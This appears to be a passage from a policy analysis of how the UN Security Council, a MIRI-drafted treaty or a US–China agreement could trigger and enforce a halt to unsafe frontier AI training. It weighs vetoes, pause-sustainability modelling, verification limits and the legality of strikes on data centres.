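A standing resolution would put the host in a weaker legal position. If the Council had already ordered all states to stop training that evaluators judged unsafe, the host's duty to stop would begin when an evaluator reported that its training was unsafe. The resolution would have to name the evaluators whose reports counted, or the host could choose its own. If the host refused to stop, it would break international law, but it could veto any penalty. Its legislature might also pass a conflicting law, as the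 US Congress did when it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite UN sanctions.

If a treaty created a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a majority of its board could find the host in breach and refer it to the Council. The host could not veto the referral, but it could veto any action the Council tried to take next. Other governments could still base their own sanctions on the board's official finding. The process could also be slow, as it was with Iran.

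The host would be in the hardest position if the Council had agreed in advance that a halt would last until the Council voted to end it. Under a rule modelled on the Iran snapback, one government could give notice of the evaluators' report, and the halt would begin unless the Council voted to let training continue. Any other permanent member could veto that permission. A thirty-day notice period like Iran's would use up half the time left in this case, so the rule would need to suspend training as soon as a government gave notice.

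For the same reason, a permanent member with a leading AI company would be very reluctant to accept such a rule. A rival could use a weak report to delay a competitor. Russia and China accepted the snapback for Iran because the alternative was sanctions they could not lift, but the United States and China are not under a halt that they need relief from.

This design also makes a halt hard to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none listed conditions under which the treaty itself would end entirely. He recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation, set up when the halt begins, specifies when development can safely resume. If the Council had to approve that step, one permanent member could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. An expiry date would avoid this,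 but then one permanent member could end the halt by vetoing its renewal.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the result depends on the size of the training run and which country hosts it. A run of more than 10^24 operations would already be illegal for any member, whatever the evaluators reported. Below that level, the technical body could order a pause, but the United States or China could veto the order to protect its own company. Britain, France or Russia could do so only if it had gained a seat on the Executive Council. A host that had never joined the treaty would have no duty under it to stop.

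The General Assembly could meet in an emergency session within a day and call for a halt, but the host could ignore it. Britain and France obeyed the Assembly over Suez largely because the United States had financial leverage over them. The nearest equivalent for AI is control of the chip supply. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. Withholding new chips would hamper the host's later projects, but the AI company would already have the chips it needed to finish this run.

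If the host government believes the evaluators, however, it can stop its own company without anyone's permission. It then needs other governments to promise that their companies will not overtake it. It could sponsor a Council resolution itself, as Britain did over Rhodesia, and the most likely veto would come from a rival that hoped to move ahead. The Council would therefore be more useful for supporting a government that wanted to stop than for compelling one that refused.

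### How fast a trigger must act

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rival countries can keep up a pause when either might secretly resume development. The danger is that one country catches up with or passes the other before the other can respond. The main example assumes that:

- one country starts six months behind the other;
- installed computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause;
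- the follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader;
- a secret advance by the leader takes twelve months to become decisive, however much computing power has grown;
- at full speed, developers need eighteen months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe on the way.

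Several of these numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats them as judgments for an illustrative scenario, not as predictions.

If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier. If it started two years in, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have much more computing power for the secret project. Monitoring must become more intensive as this time shrinks. Once it falls below about 6.9 months, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating outweighs the benefits of cooperation for the two countries. In the main example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause.

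The 18.9-month limit depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. If each country also commits to safety research that the other can verify, the limit rises to 25.5 months. None of these changes alone would sustain the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

Gan's main example allows no time for organising a response. A rough calculation with the same equations suggests that a two-month delay would bring the limit forward from month 18.9 to about month 11. The Council can act in much less than two months, as it did over Korea in 1950, but it took more than three months to support a ceasefire during the Covid-19 pandemic.

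The response to cheating in Gan's model also differs from a Council sanction. A country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own development, and each country complies because it expects the other to do this. A halt that bound every country until the Council lifted it would make that response illegal, which could weaken the threat that deters cheating. To avoid this, the halt could release the injured country automatically once inspectors confirmed a breach, but then a mistaken finding could restart the race.

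Inspectors can confirm a breach only if governments request inspections. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that members of the chemical weapons treaty have never used their right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Scher also reports that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for inspectors to find reliably. Triggering a halt quickly would do little to stop research that nobody had detected.

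Gan's model measures how quickly a rival could catch up, not how quickly a dangerous system could escape. In the hypothetical case, the company would finish its training run in two months, and the AI might cause harm before then. A trigger for that danger should suspend training within days of the evaluators' report and leave any dispute about their findings until afterwards.

### What the Council adds and what it costs

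The best reason to involve the Council is that it can bind states that never signed a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the next most advanced developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The Council could order every government to prohibit the training that agreement banned, and its order would override conflicting trade agreements. It could also authorise sanctions, or even force, that would otherwise be open to legal challenge.

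However, no halt will work without the United States and China, and both can already refuse to join one. Going to the Council also gives Britain, France and Russia a veto, and requires the votes of at least four elected members. Each of these governments could ask for something in return for its support, including on subjects unrelated to AI, since Council members often let disputes over one subject affect how they deal with another.

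Supporters of the Council can answer that these three countries would have bargaining power even without a veto, because they have nuclear weapons and large economies and would be hard to force to obey. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members will join an agreement only if it serves their national interests. So the three extra vetoes partly reflect an obstacle that also exists outside the Council.

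A Russian veto would block a Council order for everyone, though, while a treaty that Russia declined to join would remain in force among the others, who could try to persuade Russia later. That is a strong argument against making a halt depend on the Council from the start. If Scher and colleagues are right about how long other countries would need to catch up, the two leading governments could stop first and use the next year or so to bring in the rest.

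### Agreement first, resolution afterwards

Governments could combine the two routes. The United States and China would first agree on limits and inspections, and the Council would then order all states to comply with the same terms. The Council followed a similar sequence with the plan for Syria's chemical weapons and the nuclear deal with Iran, acting after the governments most likely to use a veto had settled their differences.

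Those resolutions mainly concerned one country. An AI resolution would impose lasting duties on everyone, so it would revive the objections that India, Pakistan and others raised to resolution 1540, with the added complaint that two governments had written the rules. Britain, France and Russia would also have reason to object, because under MIRI's draft, medium-sized training runs on their territory would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The three countries would probably ask for seats on the Executive Council in return. If the Executive Council kept its consensus rule, each new seat would carry a veto, so the two leading powers could recreate the Security Council's problem within their own treaty.

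They could offer a lesser role. The draft already lets the Executive Council invite other governments to join debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Whether Britain, France and Russia would accept that probably depends on how worried they were about AI by then.

The United States and China might also worry about whether they could later withdraw. MIRI's draft allows a member to leave with twelve months' notice, provided it first gives up the chips and equipment that would let it build dangerous systems. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. But leaving the treaty would not cancel a Council order, and any permanent member could veto the order's repeal. The two governments would therefore probably want an order that expired on a fixed date or ended with the treaty.

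The limit of 10^24 operations may also have to come down, because improved training methods will produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. If the Council wrote the figure into its resolution, any permanent member could veto a change. The Council could instead order states to follow the latest limits set by the treaty's technical body. That would be faster, but it would bind governments outside the treaty to future rules that they could neither see in advance nor vote on.

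The combined route is still safer than starting in the Council. If the treaty can take effect without Council approval, a veto blocks only the attempt to bind outsiders, and the United States and China remain bound to each other. But the two leading powers must first agree, and the combined route would not settle how to punish an outsider that broke the order. That would need another Council vote, unless the resolution already specified the penalties and brought them into force automatically.

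### The legal limits of going around the Council

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. For example, a US–China agreement could not by itself make it illegal for India or Brazil to train a large model. Rules can also become binding on all states through custom, when states generally follow them and accept them as law. The Center on International Cooperation argues that repeated statements in Council debates help form such rules on AI and conflict. But customary rules usually take years to form, and a state that objects consistently from the beginning can often remain exempt.

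Treaty members can still lawfully refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, subject to their trade agreements. MIRI's draft depends on this, since it would allow only members to have large AI clusters and would normally prevent outsiders from buying the chips for one. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it is not a UN member and China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one used for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

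Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the use of force, except with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence under Article 51, which refers to an "armed attack". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and claims that the scale and speed of the threat may justify acting pre-emptively. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is much further from an armed attack, even if the model might later prove disastrous. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

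Members of MIRI's agreement would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, so a government that attacked a member could at least argue that the target had consented in advance. It could not argue this about a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments are willing to carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are lawful.

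Governments that wanted to attack a data centre without the Council's authorisation might also cite Kosovo. In September 1998 the Council found that the worsening situation there threatened peace and security in the region (resolution 1199), but it did not authorise force, which Russia and China opposed. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia anyway, to stop its forces from killing and expelling Kosovo Albanians. Two days later Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing, but the Council rejected the draft by twelve votes to three.

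The campaign lasted 78 days. On 10 June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw its forces, the Council adopted resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international security force. The Council did not declare in the resolution that the bombing had been lawful. An independent commission of experts concluded in 2000 that the intervention had been "illegal but legitimate". Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction and so never ruled on the bombing.

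NATO's supporters argued that a veto should not protect a government that was attacking its own people. Critics replied that if a group of states may decide this for itself, others will claim the same right, and Russia later cited Kosovo to defend its actions in Ukraine. The supporters' argument would be harder to apply to AI. In Kosovo the victims were already visible, while an attack on a data centre would rest on a disputed forecast. Yugoslavia also had no nuclear weapons, whereas all five permanent members do.

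After Kosovo, governments also have reason to be wary of a finding that imposes no measures. NATO members cited earlier Council resolutions to justify the bombing, although no resolution authorised it. A permanent member with large data centres might therefore veto even a mild statement that uncontrolled AI training threatens the peace, in case another country later cited it to justify a strike.

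### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about a halt. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

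On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. But he said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

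Nothing in the September announcements or Bessent's speech would limit training or let one country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still help trigger a halt later, because a government that learned of a loss of control could warn the other within hours. However, each government would apparently decide what to report, and neither has said what the other should do after a warning.

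Scher and colleagues include similar steps in a six-stage path to their agreement. The second stage includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials, advance notice of major training runs, and yearly confidential disclosures about high-risk AI systems. Negotiations on a ban above 10^24 operations come in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth.
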